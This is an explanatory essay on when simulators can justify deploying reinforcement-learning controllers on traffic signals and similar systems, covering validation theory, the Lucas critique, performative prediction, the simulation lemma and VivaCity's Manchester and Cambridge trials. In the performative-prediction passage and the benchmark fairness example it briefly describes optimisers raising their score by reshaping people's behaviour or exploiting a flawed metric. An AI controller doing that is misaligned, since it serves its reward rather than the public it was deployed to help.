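# When a simulation can justify putting an AI controller in charge of traffic, energy or epidemics

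## What a simulation must predict before a controller is deployed

A controller is a program that repeatedly observes a system and chooses actions to steer it. A household thermostat is a simple example. Researchers and companies now use machine learning to build controllers for systems that involve many people, such as road networks, heating and car charging across whole neighbourhoods, and epidemic testing programmes. They usually train and test these controllers in a simulator, a computer model of the real system, because trial and error on the public is slow and expensive and can hurt people.

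A city or health agency deciding whether to switch on an AI controller relies on a simulator's forecast. The forecast can fail as any engineering model can, through a wrong number or a missing process. It can also fail because people notice the controller and change what they do. Drivers may take other roads, residents may override the thermostat, and students may skip a test. A simulator can fit years of past data and still get this reaction wrong, because the data predate the controller.

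### One traffic light

For example, a signal at a junction of two roads might give each road 30 seconds of green in turn. This fixed plan is the baseline, the existing method that engineers compare a new controller against. Every five seconds, the new controller receives a count of waiting cars from detectors in the road and decides which road gets the green. Its policy is the rule that turns counts into decisions.

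In reinforcement learning, a training program finds the policy by trial and error, instead of an engineer writing it by hand. The engineer chooses a numerical reward, such as minus one point for every car waiting at each step, and the program starts with a policy close to random. It runs the policy for an hour of traffic, records which decisions came before high and low rewards, adjusts the policy's parameters to make the better decisions more likely, and runs it again. A thousand such hours may take an afternoon to simulate on a computer, but at a real junction they would mean six weeks of mostly bad signal timing.

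The simulator for this job is often an agent-based model, which represents individual people, vehicles or households and produces the overall outcome from their interactions. Each simulated car has a position, a speed, a destination and a rule for following the car in front. A queue forms when cars arrive faster than they leave, without anyone programming it. Nobody has measured some of the model's parameters at this junction, such as how long drivers take to move off after the light changes. Calibration means adjusting these parameters until the simulated queues match those in the detector records.

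Verification means checking that the code correctly computes the intended model; a bug that counts every turning car twice is a verification failure. Validation means checking that the model represents the real system well enough for a stated use. If a model assumes that every driver brakes at amber, code that implements it correctly would pass verification, but the model could still fail validation at a junction where half the drivers speed up. The sim-to-real gap is the difference that remains between the controller's performance in the simulator and its performance on the street.

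### Models of open systems

Modellers have often used "validation" to claim more than this. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, objected that government agencies were calling models "validated" to mean that the models showed how the world really works. They argued that nobody can establish this, because a proposition can be proved true only in a closed system, such as symbolic logic, where every component is independently known to be correct. A groundwater model is open because it depends on the properties of the rock at every point, and measuring them all would mean digging up the region.

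A good fit to data does not show that a model is right, because several different models can produce the same output and two errors can cancel. Concluding from the fit that the model is right is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Suppose a traffic light turns green for 20 seconds every minute, and a detector shows that the queue just clears by the end of each green. A simulator with 10 cars arriving per minute and one leaving every two seconds of green reproduces this record exactly. So does a simulator with 12 cars arriving per minute and a departure rate 20% higher, so the record gives no reason to prefer either. If the green is cut to 15 seconds, the first simulator predicts a queue of 150 cars after an hour, and the second predicts 180.

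Calibration tends to hide a model's failure to predict new data. Modellers commonly tune a model on one part of the data and test it on the rest. Oreskes and colleagues noted that the model usually does poorly on the test and that modellers then tune it again, which turns the test data into more calibration data. They called the resulting fit "forced empirical adequacy". They also cited a review of five follow-up studies of hydrological models, in which none of the models had predicted the future accurately. Either the modellers had conceived the system wrongly, or something changed that they had not anticipated. Five studies is a small sample, but the same reasons for failure apply in other fields.

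They suspected that economic models and models in artificial intelligence were in the same position, and a model of a road junction certainly is. A junction belongs to an open social system, which means the modeller cannot fix or fully list the people in it, their behaviour or the outside influences on them. A supermarket opens nearby, a navigation app starts sending lorries down a side street, or the school term ends. Traffic also presents a difficulty that groundwater does not, because drivers turn up when a road becomes fast, whereas rock does not become more porous because a model forecast that it would be a good place for a waste store.

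Oreskes and colleagues concluded that models serve mainly as guides to further study, which gives a city little help in deciding whether to deploy a signal controller. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, starts from the same worry but offers a more usable approach. Most models contain assumptions that their makers know to be false, so it makes little sense to ask whether the evidence confirms the model as a whole. Evaluators can instead test the narrower hypothesis that the model is adequate for a particular purpose. On Parker's account, a model is adequate if a certain kind of user, working with a certain method in a certain range of circumstances, is very likely to achieve the purpose with it. Adequacy therefore depends on more than the fit between model and target. A simulator may describe a junction well and still be inadequate if its output amplifies errors from the city's old detectors.

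A simulation can be adequate in this sense for one question but not another. The same traffic simulator might reliably rank two timing plans for next Tuesday but be useless for predicting travel times a year after a new controller goes in. When evidence for an ambitious purpose is lacking, Parker advises looking for evidence for an easier one that is still of interest. Direct tests, where one uses the model as intended and sees whether it succeeds, give the best evidence. For an untried controller, a direct test would require deployment, so evaluators have to start with indirect tests, such as checking whether the simulator would have predicted the effect of an earlier change to the signals. They must then argue that the earlier change resembles the new one in the respects that matter.

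The notes to the 1994 article contain an objection to requiring only that a model be adequate for a given purpose. Somebody has to set the purpose and the tolerance, and that choice can be self-serving. For example, a model can be "adequate" for showing compliance with a regulation without showing whether the regulation is any good. The objection is sound, and it is a reason to write down, before the simulation runs, which quantity it must predict and how large an error would change the decision. It does not favour any rival standard.

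### The two parts of the gap

For a controller of people, that quantity is performance after people have got used to it. Write S for the travel time in the simulator, H for the real travel time if everybody went on behaving as they did under the old signals, and R for the real travel time once they have adjusted. The sim-to-real gap is then

R − S = (H − S) + (R − H).

The term H − S is the simulator's error when people's behaviour does not change. The term R − H comes from the behavioural response, which is the change in what people do that the controller causes. The split matters because there can be excellent evidence for one term and none for the other.

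For example, the travel time t on a road might be 10 + q/100 minutes, where q is the flow in cars per hour. The flow also depends on the travel time, with q = 2000 − 50t, so each extra minute deters 50 drivers an hour. Both equations hold only when t = 20 and q = 1000, so the detectors record those values. A new controller then handles traffic more efficiently, which changes the travel time to 10 + q/150.

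A simulator that keeps the flow at 1000 predicts a travel time of 16.7 minutes, a saving of 3.3 minutes. But at 16.7 minutes the road attracts more than 1000 drivers. Solving t = 10 + (2000 − 50t)/150 gives t = 17.5, with a flow of 1125. The real saving is therefore 2.5 minutes, a quarter less than predicted. The simulator's formula for the road is exactly right, so the whole gap of 0.8 minutes comes from drivers changing their behaviour.

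The result depends entirely on the number 50, which cannot be determined from the record of 1000 cars at 20 minutes because any demand line through that point fits equally well. The table shows the results for other lines, with the same road and controller. Under the old signals, drivers spent a total of 20,000 vehicle-minutes on the road each hour.

| Extra drivers per hour for each minute saved | Travel time (minutes) | Flow (cars per hour) | Share of predicted saving achieved | Total vehicle-minutes per hour |
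|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed demand) | 16.7 | 1000 | 100% | 16,700 |
| 50 | 17.5 | 1125 | 75% | 19,700 |
| 150 | 18.3 | 1250 | 50% | 22,900 |
| 300 | 18.9 | 1333 | 33% | 25,200 |

Total time on the road, shown in the last column, is a natural reward for a signal controller. At fixed demand, the simulator predicts that the controller will cut it by 17 per cent. If demand responds modestly, as in the worked example, the total falls by less than 2 per cent, and with a stronger response it rises, even though every driver gets through faster than before. Whether that counts as failure depends on the controller's purpose. The additional drivers presumably benefit from trips they did not make before, while people who live beside the road only get more traffic.

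In practice both terms are present. Suppose the controller performs slightly worse than the simulator predicted, and the true travel time is 10 + q/140 minutes. An engineer who measures 17.1 minutes in the first week, before drivers have noticed the change, concludes that the simulator was off by half a minute. After some months the travel time is 17.9 minutes, and more than a third of the predicted saving has been lost.

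Common tests of a controller measure different terms. In shadow mode, the controller runs on live data but its decisions have no effect, so drivers have nothing to respond to and the test cannot measure R − H. A switchback test turns the controller on and off in randomly ordered periods at the same site. It measures real performance, but if the periods last a day and drivers take a month to change their habits, it mostly measures H. Comparing treated junctions with untreated ones introduces interference, which means that treating one place affects outcomes in others. Cars that the new signal attracts have left some other road, and that road may be in the comparison group.

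### The Lucas critique and performative prediction

Economists met this problem in the early 1970s, when they were using large statistical models fitted to past data to simulate the effects of taxes and monetary policy. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas accepted that these models forecast the next few quarters well but argued that this did not make them useful for comparing policies. His objection was that a policy change can alter how the economy works, so even a model that described the earlier economy without error could mispredict the effects of the change. The difference between how the economy truly worked before and after the change is the R − H of the travel-time example.

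The argument is that the equations of such a model summarise people's decisions, which depend on what they expect. A change of policy changes what it is reasonable to expect, so it also changes the equations. One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Economists had estimated its effect by assuming that firms regard every tax change as permanent. But a credit meant to fight recessions is temporary, and firms that know this will hurry to buy while it lasts. Lucas calculated that switching on a credit that is typically off for five years and then on for one would raise desired investment about 4.5 times as much as the standard method implied. This figure relies on a simplified assumption about how fast firms adjust, and Lucas expected a more realistic one to reduce it somewhat.

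In the worked example, a demand equation could add the missing response to the simulator, but the figure of 50 would have to be estimated, perhaps from days when roadworks slowed the traffic. Drivers know that roadworks are temporary. A lasting improvement may lead some of them to change jobs or move house, so the response could be several times larger. An agent-based model has the same weakness, however many people it simulates, if the rules for their behaviour come from data gathered under the old policy.

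Lucas argued that people's responses to a fixed and publicly understood rule may be predictable, because people and forecasters then share a view of what the policy will do, but that responses to a string of unannounced decisions are not. Policy makers who want to forecast how citizens will react "must take the latter into their confidence". A learned policy with thousands of parameters, which its operator retrains every few weeks, is more like the unannounced decisions.

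*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) makes a version of this argument for machine learning. Standard theory assumes that data come from a fixed distribution. The paper replaces this with a distribution map D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that results when somebody deploys a model with parameters θ and acts on its predictions. Its examples include traffic forecasts that alter traffic. The goal is to minimise the performative risk, which is the expected loss of the model θ on data from D(θ). Changing θ changes both the model and the distribution of the data, and usually nobody knows the map.

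The usual remedy is to retrain on fresh data whenever performance slips. If retraining converges, it ends at what Perdomo and colleagues call a performatively stable model, one that is the best possible for the data it brings about. In the travel-time example, repeatedly feeding drivers' reactions back into the simulator moves the forecast from 16.7 minutes to 17.8, then 17.4, and eventually towards 17.5. If each minute saved attracts 300 extra drivers, the forecasts swing ever more widely and never settle on 18.9 minutes, even though that forecast would prove correct. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, curved like a bowl) and the data distribution does not react too strongly to changes in the model. It can fail to converge if any of these conditions is not met. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative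 Prediction* (2026) later removed the condition on how the distribution reacts for a broad class of algorithms that learn continuously.

A stable model is not necessarily the best one, however. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias shifts towards whatever the model predicts. With a base lean of 0.2 and a feedback strength of 0.2, the stable model predicts heads with probability 0.75, and heads comes up 75 per cent of the time. The model with the lowest loss predicts 0.83, and heads comes up 77 per cent of the time. Its forecast is less accurate, but it scores better because the exaggeration pushes the coin further towards heads and makes the outcome more predictable. An optimiser controlling a real system can likewise increase its reward by changing people instead of serving them.

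The framework also assumes that the same model always induces the same distribution. But drivers learn and form habits, so traffic in a controller's second year may differ from traffic in its first week even if the controller hasn't changed.

### A response with the unexpected sign

In the examples so far, the response went in the expected direction and only its size was in doubt. With Minnesota's MnPASS lanes, even the expected direction seems to have been wrong. Carpools use these lanes, on two freeways around Minneapolis, for free, and solo drivers can enter for a toll between $0.25 and $8. The controller is a pricing algorithm that resets the toll every three minutes. It raises the toll when the lane fills up, on the assumption that a higher price keeps drivers out.

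Janson and Levinson, in *HOT or Not* (2014), found that more drivers entered a toll lane when the toll rose. In two years of records, when the price rose by 10 per cent, demand for the lane tended to rise afterwards by about 3 to 8 per cent. They also ran three field experiments without telling drivers. In the third, they changed the pricing algorithm on Interstate 394 for five weeks so that it charged more at a given level of traffic. Compared with the same days a year earlier, and after subtracting the year-on-year change in the preceding weeks, the price in the morning peak rose by 41 per cent, the density of cars in the lane by 14 per cent and the number of paying solo drivers by 4 per cent.

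They attribute this to drivers taking a high toll as a sign of congestion. The signs before the entrance show a price but no travel times, so a high price suggests that the ordinary lanes are jammed ahead. Carpools, which pay nothing, also used the lane slightly more during the third experiment, which fits this explanation. If this is right, fewer drivers would still pay a higher toll for the same expected time saving, but a higher toll leads them to expect a larger saving.

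The evidence is weaker than the headline result suggests. Traffic and tolls both climb as rush hour builds, so a rise in one will tend to precede a rise in the other even if drivers ignore the price. The experiments were also not randomised. A little under half of the 14 per cent increase in density comes from a fall in the comparison weeks. The new settings should have raised the average price by about 15 per cent, but it rose much more. This suggests that the lane was busier that winter for other reasons, which would also have pushed up the toll. The two earlier experiments gave inconsistent results, and in the first the number of paying solo drivers fell by 2 per cent. Overall, the usual deterrent effect of tolls was probably weak or absent at these prices and may have been reversed.

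Even that is enough to make a simulator predict the wrong response to a toll. A modeller who gave simulated drivers an ordinary demand curve and full knowledge of travel times would leave out the mechanism that Janson and Levinson propose. The simulator would then show a higher toll reducing traffic in the lane. A higher toll on the real road could instead attract more cars, which would raise the toll again until it deterred drivers or reached its cap.

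### What optimisation adds

The discussion so far takes the controller as given. In practice, an optimiser selects it for its score in the simulator, which makes the simulator's errors worse than for a controller chosen some other way.

Suppose 100 controllers perform equally well in reality, and a simulator scores each one with an independent, normally distributed error that averages zero. Each score is a fair estimate on its own, but if an engineer picks the top scorer, it will look better than it is by about 2.5 standard deviations on average, because that is the expected value of the highest of 100 such errors. If the standard deviation is half a minute of travel time, the winning score overstates the saving by about a minute and a quarter. The average overstatement grows from about 1.5 standard deviations with 10 candidates to about 3.9 with 10,000, even though the chosen controller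 is no better.

Real candidates differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. If true quality varies as much as the errors do, the exaggeration for the best of 100 drops to about 1.8 standard deviations. The errors are also not independent, because all the candidates share one simulator. Scoring the winner again on fresh random traffic removes the error due to luck, but not the error due to mistakes in the model.

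Reinforcement learning makes this problem worse than picking from a list does, because it searches a huge space of policies and moves steadily towards whatever the simulator rewards. Suppose the simulated drivers set off the instant the light turns green, while real drivers take a second or two. This error barely affects a fixed plan with long greens, but training will produce a policy built around rapid switching, which carries no penalty in the simulator. The calibrated simulator may still have matched the old plan's queues perfectly.

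### The simulation lemma

One might hope that a sufficiently accurate simulator makes all this harmless. A standard result of reinforcement learning theory, the simulation lemma, gives the guarantee that accuracy buys. Let the reward at each step lie between 0 and 1, and let a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, reduce the weight of later rewards. The value of a policy is its expected discounted total, which can be at most 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 the maximum is 100, and the policy in effect looks about 100 steps ahead. Suppose that from any situation the simulator's probabilities for the next step differ from the true ones by at most ε in total variation, meaning that no event has a probability that is off by more than ε. If the simulator also has the rewards right, then the value of any policy in the simulator differs from its real value by at most

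γε/(1 − γ)².

A mistake at one step sends a fraction ε of the probability to the wrong situation, which in the worst case loses all later reward, up to 1/(1 − γ). Such a mistake can occur at each of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, so the bound contains the square of this quantity. If a simulator is wrong by only one percentage point per step (ε = 0.01), which is better than anyone could hope for with human behaviour, and γ = 0.99, the bound on the gap between simulated and real scores is 99 out of a possible 100. The guarantee therefore doesn't rule out that a controller that scores 99 in the simulator could score 0 in deployment.

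*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that the bound is too pessimistic. The usual proof allows the simulator to misplace another 1 per cent of the probability at every step for ever, which eventually adds up to more than 100 per cent. The paper instead tracks how much the simulated and real futures still overlap, a share that shrinks by at most 1 per cent per step. This gives a bound of about 49.7 for the same numbers. The new bound can't be improved without further assumptions, because a system with two situations attains it. The real system stays in a situation that yields a reward of 1 per step for ever, while the simulator moves 1 per cent of the time to another that yields nothing.

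An error of up to 49.7 out of 100 is still very large, and it applies to a policy fixed in advance. The case that matters here is a policy trained in the simulator. Lobel and Parr show that such a policy may fall short of the best policy for the real system by up to twice the fixed-policy error. That limit is 99.4 out of 100, so the guarantee again rules out almost nothing. To bring the error for a fixed policy below 5 out of 100, the simulator would have to be accurate to within about 0.05 percentage points at every step.

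These are worst cases, and a real simulator may do far better, since its errors can be harmless or cancel out. The lemma's bound is also much smaller for short horizons. At γ = 0.9, where the policy looks about ten steps ahead, a one-point error causes a loss of at most 0.9 out of 10. A traffic signal that clears the present queue is closer to this case than a testing policy for a whole university term. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from the tightness result that progress has to come from training simulators differently, because sharper analysis can add little.

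The harder problem is knowing ε, because the lemma needs a limit on the error in every situation the new policy can reach, while the data come from situations the old policy produced. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a variant that replaces the uniform limit with an average error on the data and adds a term that grows with the distance between the new policy and the one that generated the data. The guarantee from the old records therefore weakens as the controller departs from the baseline, and that departure is usually the reason for wanting the controller. Both versions also compare the simulator with one fixed reality. If drivers respond to the controller, the true probabilities shift when it is switched on, and ε has to cover that shift too. Records from before the deployment can't put a limit on that part of the error unless they include earlier changes to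 which people responded in a similar way.

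## Traffic signals trained in simulators

Traffic signals are fairly easy to simulate because queues form and clear within minutes, detectors can measure them, and a driver at a red light has few choices. Researchers have applied reinforcement learning to signals for about two decades, mostly in simulation. VivaCity, a British company that makes camera sensors for roads, has taken a controller from the simulator to public junctions in Manchester and Cambridge.

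### How a signal controller learns

*Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control* (Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues, 2020) describes how VivaCity and the University of Warwick trained a controller for a four-armed junction in Greater Manchester. They modelled the junction in SUMO, which simulates each car separately, and calibrated the model with three and a half months of flow and journey-time records from VivaCity's cameras.

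British engineers call a set of green lights that can safely show together a stage, while most of the research literature calls it a phase. This junction has four stages, and the controller chooses between two, one for the main road and one for the side roads. The signals pass through a third stage, for right turns, before the main-road green. The fourth is for pedestrians, whom the model leaves out. The controller receives data on how full each lane's detection zone is and which stage is showing, recorded every 0.6 seconds over the past 12 seconds.

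A neural network uses this record to estimate the future reward from each of the two stages, and the controller picks the stage with the higher estimate. If that stage is already green, it stays green for another 0.6 seconds before the controller chooses again. Otherwise, a simulated roadside unit starts the changeover and enforces minimum green times and safety intervals. During training, the controller sometimes picks a stage at random so that the program also learns the results of other choices. The program adjusts the network so that its estimates are closer to the rewards that followed. Training starts with light traffic and builds up to more cars than the junction can handle.

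The choice of reward made a large difference. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues compared a dozen rewards, each a plausible goal for a city. In the heaviest traffic, cars waited an average of 14 seconds under a controller rewarded for average speed, scaled by demand, and 29 seconds under one rewarded for reducing the total stopped time since its last action. The team trained ten controllers for each reward and reported the best one, so these figures don't show how a typical training run performs.

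The controller's discount factor was 0.8, so it accounts for rewards only about five decisions ahead. Over such a short horizon, the simulation lemma gives a fairly strong guarantee, but only for the discounted reward. The city cares about waiting over the whole rush hour, and a queue that doesn't clear during one green light can delay cars for many cycles.

### One simulator standing in for the street

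*Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) measured how much performance such controllers lose when conditions differ from those in training. The researchers trained controllers in CityFlow, a simulator written for reinforcement learning on large road networks, then ran them in SUMO, which stood in for the real world. Because they controlled both environments, they could introduce one mismatch at a time and measure its effect exactly.

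The benchmark has ten road networks with between 1 and 16 signals, drawn from five cities: Tempe and Bullhead City in the United States, Cologne and Ingolstadt in Germany, and Hangzhou in China. Two types of controller served as starting points. DQN learns in the way described above, and PressLight has a reward based on the difference between the queues before and after the junction. The team introduced 33 mismatches and sorted them by the part of the control problem that changed.

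| Gap | Mismatch introduced in SUMO | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Noisy counts, dead detectors, detection zones of only 10 to 100 metres, and combinations of these | 16 |
| Action: delay | A requested change takes effect 20 to 60 seconds later | 4 |
| Action: restricted order | The signal plan forbids some changes from one phase to another | 5 |
| Transition | Drivers accelerate, brake and follow differently, as with heavy loads, rain or snow | 4 |
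| Reward | The city's real objective gives weight to emissions, near-misses or fairness | 4 |

Delay between a controller's request and the signal change hurt performance the most. Some real signals display a countdown, and a requested change takes effect only when the countdown ends. The controllers in the benchmark decide every ten seconds, so with a 20-second countdown, two earlier decisions are still pending whenever a controller makes a new one. A controller may request green for a long queue that keeps growing during the countdown, then get the green when another road needs it more. Across the ten networks, a 20-second delay increased the average trip time under the DQN controllers by a median of about 400 seconds. Without the delay, average trip times ranged from 30 to 355 seconds.

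The delay also harms controllers that don't use machine learning, such as MaxPressure, a hand-written rule that always gives green to the phase with the largest difference between the queues before and after the junction. At the single junction in Tempe, the delay raised the average trip under MaxPressure from 152 seconds to 567. This mismatch is the easiest to avoid because an engineer can check before training whether the signals have a countdown.

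### Estimating the change or training for anything

Al Rafi and colleagues then tested 18 methods for reducing the loss. Several use domain randomisation, which draws new conditions at random for every training episode, such as how hard drivers brake or how many detectors fail. The hope is that a policy that copes with all of them will also cope with the real road. Other methods try to work out how the real system differs from the simulator and correct for the difference.

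For delay, the second approach clearly worked better. The Delayed-Q method learns to predict how traffic will develop while pending decisions take effect, and chooses an action for the predicted situation. Under a 20-second delay, it cut the median added travel time from about 400 seconds to 22. A controller that had trained with the same delay but still acted on the current queue added about 300 seconds, so training under the right conditions didn't help much when the controller lacked the information it needed. Delayed-Q also kept most of its advantage when the true delay was 60 seconds and the method still assumed 20. Its weakest result was at the single junction in Hangzhou, where it removed only about an eighth of the loss from a 20-second delay.

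Faulty sensors gave a similar result on average. The lowest median loss came from a network that reconstructs the true vehicle counts from the corrupted ones before passing them to the controller. It did better than methods that compress the readings into a form meant to be unaffected by the corruption, probably because making a policy insensitive to its sensors discards information that is useful when they work, whereas reconstruction keeps as much of that information as possible.

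When driving behaviour changed, estimation lost its advantage. Estimating the new driving parameters recovered about as much as randomising over a wide range of them. Grounded action transformation, developed for robots, also tries to learn how the simulator differs from the real system. It uses observations from the real system to predict what an action would lead to there, then replaces the action in the simulator with one that produces the same result. The controller then continues training in this more realistic simulator. The basic version of the method recovered almost nothing, but a version that accounts for uncertainty in the predictions did about as well as the other methods. When the signal plan forbade certain changes, domain randomisation combined with a filter that blocks forbidden requests worked best.

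The averages also don't include the time that estimation takes in the real system. The methods that learn about driving behaviour from that system used 100 one-hour episodes in it. On a street, that would mean 100 hours of traffic under a partly adapted controller. Domain randomisation over driving behaviour used no episodes in the real system.

The choice of which conditions to vary in a simulator also matters as much as whether any are varied. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026) trained one controller on a single pattern of origins and destinations and another on a diverse set. The first worked well on similar patterns but got worse when origins and destinations differed substantially, while the second kept outperforming conventional control even on patterns very unlike those in its training.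 The junction was imaginary, with SUMO's default driver settings and no right turns, so the result is about generalisation within a simulator.

### When the remedy makes things worse

At Ingolstadt's single junction, the least congested network in the benchmark, the unmodified DQN controller averaged 40 seconds per trip with mildly noisy detectors. A controller trained with domain randomisation averaged 108 seconds, twice as long as a fixed-time plan, which took 54. On the 16-junction Hangzhou network, randomisation raised the average trip under the same noise from 479 seconds to 775. But at Bullhead City's single junction, where the unmodified controller failed under heavier noise, randomisation reduced the average from 1,448 seconds to 135.

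Failed detectors caused the smallest loss of any sensor fault, and in those settings even the best remedy often left traffic worse off than no remedy. Al Rafi and colleagues averaged the five best of up to 100 evaluations for each remedy, but evaluated the unmodified controller only once. This scoring favours the remedies, so bad luck is unlikely to explain their failures, and their successes are probably somewhat smaller in practice than they appear.

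A mismatch in the reward caused a different kind of failure. The team trained the controllers on ordinary traffic measures but scored them on an objective that included terms CityFlow cannot compute. Only one of three remedies helped, a method that estimates the city's hidden priorities from trial runs. It could not do worse than leaving the controller unchanged, because it keeps the original controller as a candidate. In an early version of the benchmark, the fairness score compared how many cars from each approach road had got through the junction. A gridlocked junction scored better than a fair one, because every road was equal at zero cars. The team fixed this by also penalizing waiting time.

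The most extreme figures deserve some caution because each comes from one pretrained controller, trained with one random seed. In simulated rain, the DQN controller at Bullhead City's single junction averaged 2,147 seconds per trip, while PressLight averaged 141. On the three-junction Bullhead network in snow, DQN averaged 165 seconds and PressLight 1,004. These runs can't show whether rain itself causes long delays at the single junction or one training run happened to produce a fragile policy. The finding that congested networks lose the most depends heavily on the two Bullhead networks, so it is uncertain for the same reason.

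A more basic limit is that the "real" environment is also a simulator. Al Rafi and colleagues gave both simulators the same roads and cars, and calibrated them to agree before introducing any mismatch. Even so, the average trip under the DQN controller at the single Cologne junction took 42 seconds in CityFlow and 55 in SUMO, almost a third longer. Both are standard programs, and there is no obvious reason to expect either to be closer to real traffic.

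The benchmark contains no pedestrians. Demand is identical in both simulators, so drivers never change route, travel at another time or make an extra trip. In terms of the travel-time example, the benchmark measures a proxy for the simulator's error when behaviour is fixed, and assumes there is no behavioural response.

### VivaCity in Manchester and Cambridge

VivaCity tested its signal control on real streets with Transport for Greater Manchester, and by 2021 one controller was running five neighbouring junctions. Its conference paper that year, published in part by Highways News as *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals*, reported 45 per cent less waiting than under vehicle actuation in a simulation of six junctions. Vehicle actuation extends a green while cars keep arriving, up to a preset limit, and System D is a common British version. Early results from the street showed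 journey times 30 per cent shorter on key routes.

The company later settled on a lower figure. *Vivacity's Smart Junctions Journey for Traffic Signals*, which the company wrote and Future Transport News published, reports an average cut of 23 per cent in journey time through a junction. Connecting Cambridgeshire, a local-government digital programme, reports a 23 per cent reduction at one junction in Salford in 2021, after four years of trials at 15 junctions. Neither account names the control system VivaCity compared with its own.

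Cambridge was a harder test. The Greater Cambridge Partnership's *Smart Signals Pilot* (2021) describes a plan for the Robin Hood junction, on the edge of the city, and a group of junctions around Hills Road. Robin Hood ran on MOVA, which sets green times to reduce delays and stops or, in congestion, to get as many cars through as possible. The Hills Road junctions ran on SCOOT, which coordinates neighbouring signals. VivaCity was to install sensors at Robin Hood, then spend three months collecting data and running simulations before its controller took over.

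The company deliberately chose a strong competitor, MOVA, to test its new controller against. According to the 2022 programme of the British traffic-signal symposium, archived by JCT Consultancy, an industry expert would compare the two in as fair a trial as the company could arrange. Connecting Cambridgeshire reported that journey times for motor traffic were similar under the new controller and MOVA8, a recalibrated version of MOVA.

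| Trial | Measure | Compared with | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation of six junctions | Waiting time | Vehicle actuation or System D | 45% less |
| Manchester streets, early results | Journey time on key routes | "Existing systems" | 30% less |
| One junction in Salford | Journey time | Not stated | 23% less |
| Cambridge, motor traffic | Journey time | Recalibrated MOVA8 | Similar |

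VivaCity reports that the Cambridge pilot cut journey times by 1 per cent, but does not name the system used for comparison. Its summary of the external evaluation lists three findings, all about the sensors, including that the cameras were as accurate as detector loops in the road, and gives no journey times. The public therefore has the result for motor traffic from the company and its local partners, without the number of days it covers or a margin of error. The result may also rest on a single site, since Robin Hood was the only junction under MOVA when the pilot began. Still, a seller has little reason to understate its product's performance, so a report of no clear gain is more credible than a report of a large one would have been.

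In the pilot, pedestrians' waiting time reportedly fell by 30 per cent when the controller gave them priority, using cameras that can detect a waiting crowd. The simulation that VivaCity and Warwick published in 2020 did not include pedestrians. The improvement may owe more to the cameras and the decision to favour pedestrians than to reinforcement learning, so an older controller with both might have achieved much of it.

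### How much the baseline explains

A weaker baseline explains only part of the fall from 45 per cent to about nothing. The simulation compared the new controller with System D, which is easier to beat than MOVA. The *Microprocessor Optimised Vehicle Actuation (MOVA) 20 site trial*, by the government laboratory that developed MOVA, found that MOVA reduced delay by an average of 13 per cent compared with System D. If System D causes 100 seconds of waiting, MOVA would cause about 87 and the new controller 55, which is still 37 per cent less than MOVA.

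The measure also changed, from waiting time to journey time. Suppose a car takes 60 seconds to pass through a junction under System D and stands still for 20 of them. The new controller's 45 per cent cut in waiting would save 9 seconds, or 15 per cent of the journey. MOVA would save 2.6 seconds, so the new controller's journey would be 11 per cent shorter than MOVA's. The same performance is therefore a 45 per cent cut in waiting time compared with System D, but an 11 per cent cut in journey time compared with MOVA. These numbers are illustrative, since the split between waiting and driving varies from junction to junction. The remaining gap between 11 per cent and the Cambridge result could come from errors in the simulator, differences between the sites, or MOVA8 being better than the MOVA of the early trial.

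Recalibration probably accounts for part of the improvement too. According to VivaCity's 2021 paper, SCOOT's performance often degrades by up to 30 per cent over time because retuning it takes expensive manual work. If that means delays grow from 100 seconds to 130, retuning the old system would cut them by 23 per cent without a new controller. Comparing the new controller with the neglected system can still be reasonable, because that is what a city without money for retuning would be replacing. But the city should then know that it is paying for maintenance as much as for artificial intelligence. It should also ask how the new controller will perform after several years without retraining, which a 12-month pilot can't show.

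Kwesiga and colleagues noted that many studies compare learned controllers only with fixed-time plans, a weak baseline, although actuated control is the normal practice. Their own method reduced delay by 11 to 32 per cent compared with a well-tuned actuated controller, depending on the direction of traffic. Alsaqabi (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, reported both comparisons for a simulated junction in Kuwait. The learned controller cut delay by 46 per cent compared with a fixed-time plan and by 34 per cent compared with actuated control, so about a quarter of the larger figure came from the choice of baseline.

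No single baseline is strong everywhere. In CityFlow simulations by Al Rafi and colleagues, trips at Tempe's single junction averaged 192 seconds under a fixed-time plan, 152 under MaxPressure and 143 under the trained DQN controller. The DQN controller cut trip times by 26 per cent compared with the fixed plan, but by only 6 per cent compared with MaxPressure, which needs no training. At Ingolstadt's single junction, MaxPressure did worse than the fixed plan. A fair comparison therefore needs several baselines, each tuned for the site by someone who wants it to perform well.

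The simulator can also get the baseline wrong. On the three-junction Bullhead network, the fixed-time plan averages 335 seconds in CityFlow and 194 in SUMO, while the trained controller averages 125 and 145. The saving is therefore 63 per cent in CityFlow and 25 per cent in SUMO. Al Rafi and colleagues point out that they had matched the simulators on the trained controllers' performance, not on the fixed plan's. A city can avoid this mistake by checking that the simulator reproduces the queues under its existing controller, the only one it can compare with the street before deployment. If the simulator fails that check, its percentage savings mean very little.

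### Whether faster signals attracted traffic

None of the savings reported for Manchester or Cambridge comes with a figure for how many more cars used the junctions. The Greater Cambridge Partnership planned to record traffic flows as well as journey times, and VivaCity's cameras routinely count vehicles. But the results that Connecting Cambridgeshire and VivaCity published cover journey times and pedestrian waiting, not traffic flows, so they don't show whether faster signals drew in more traffic.

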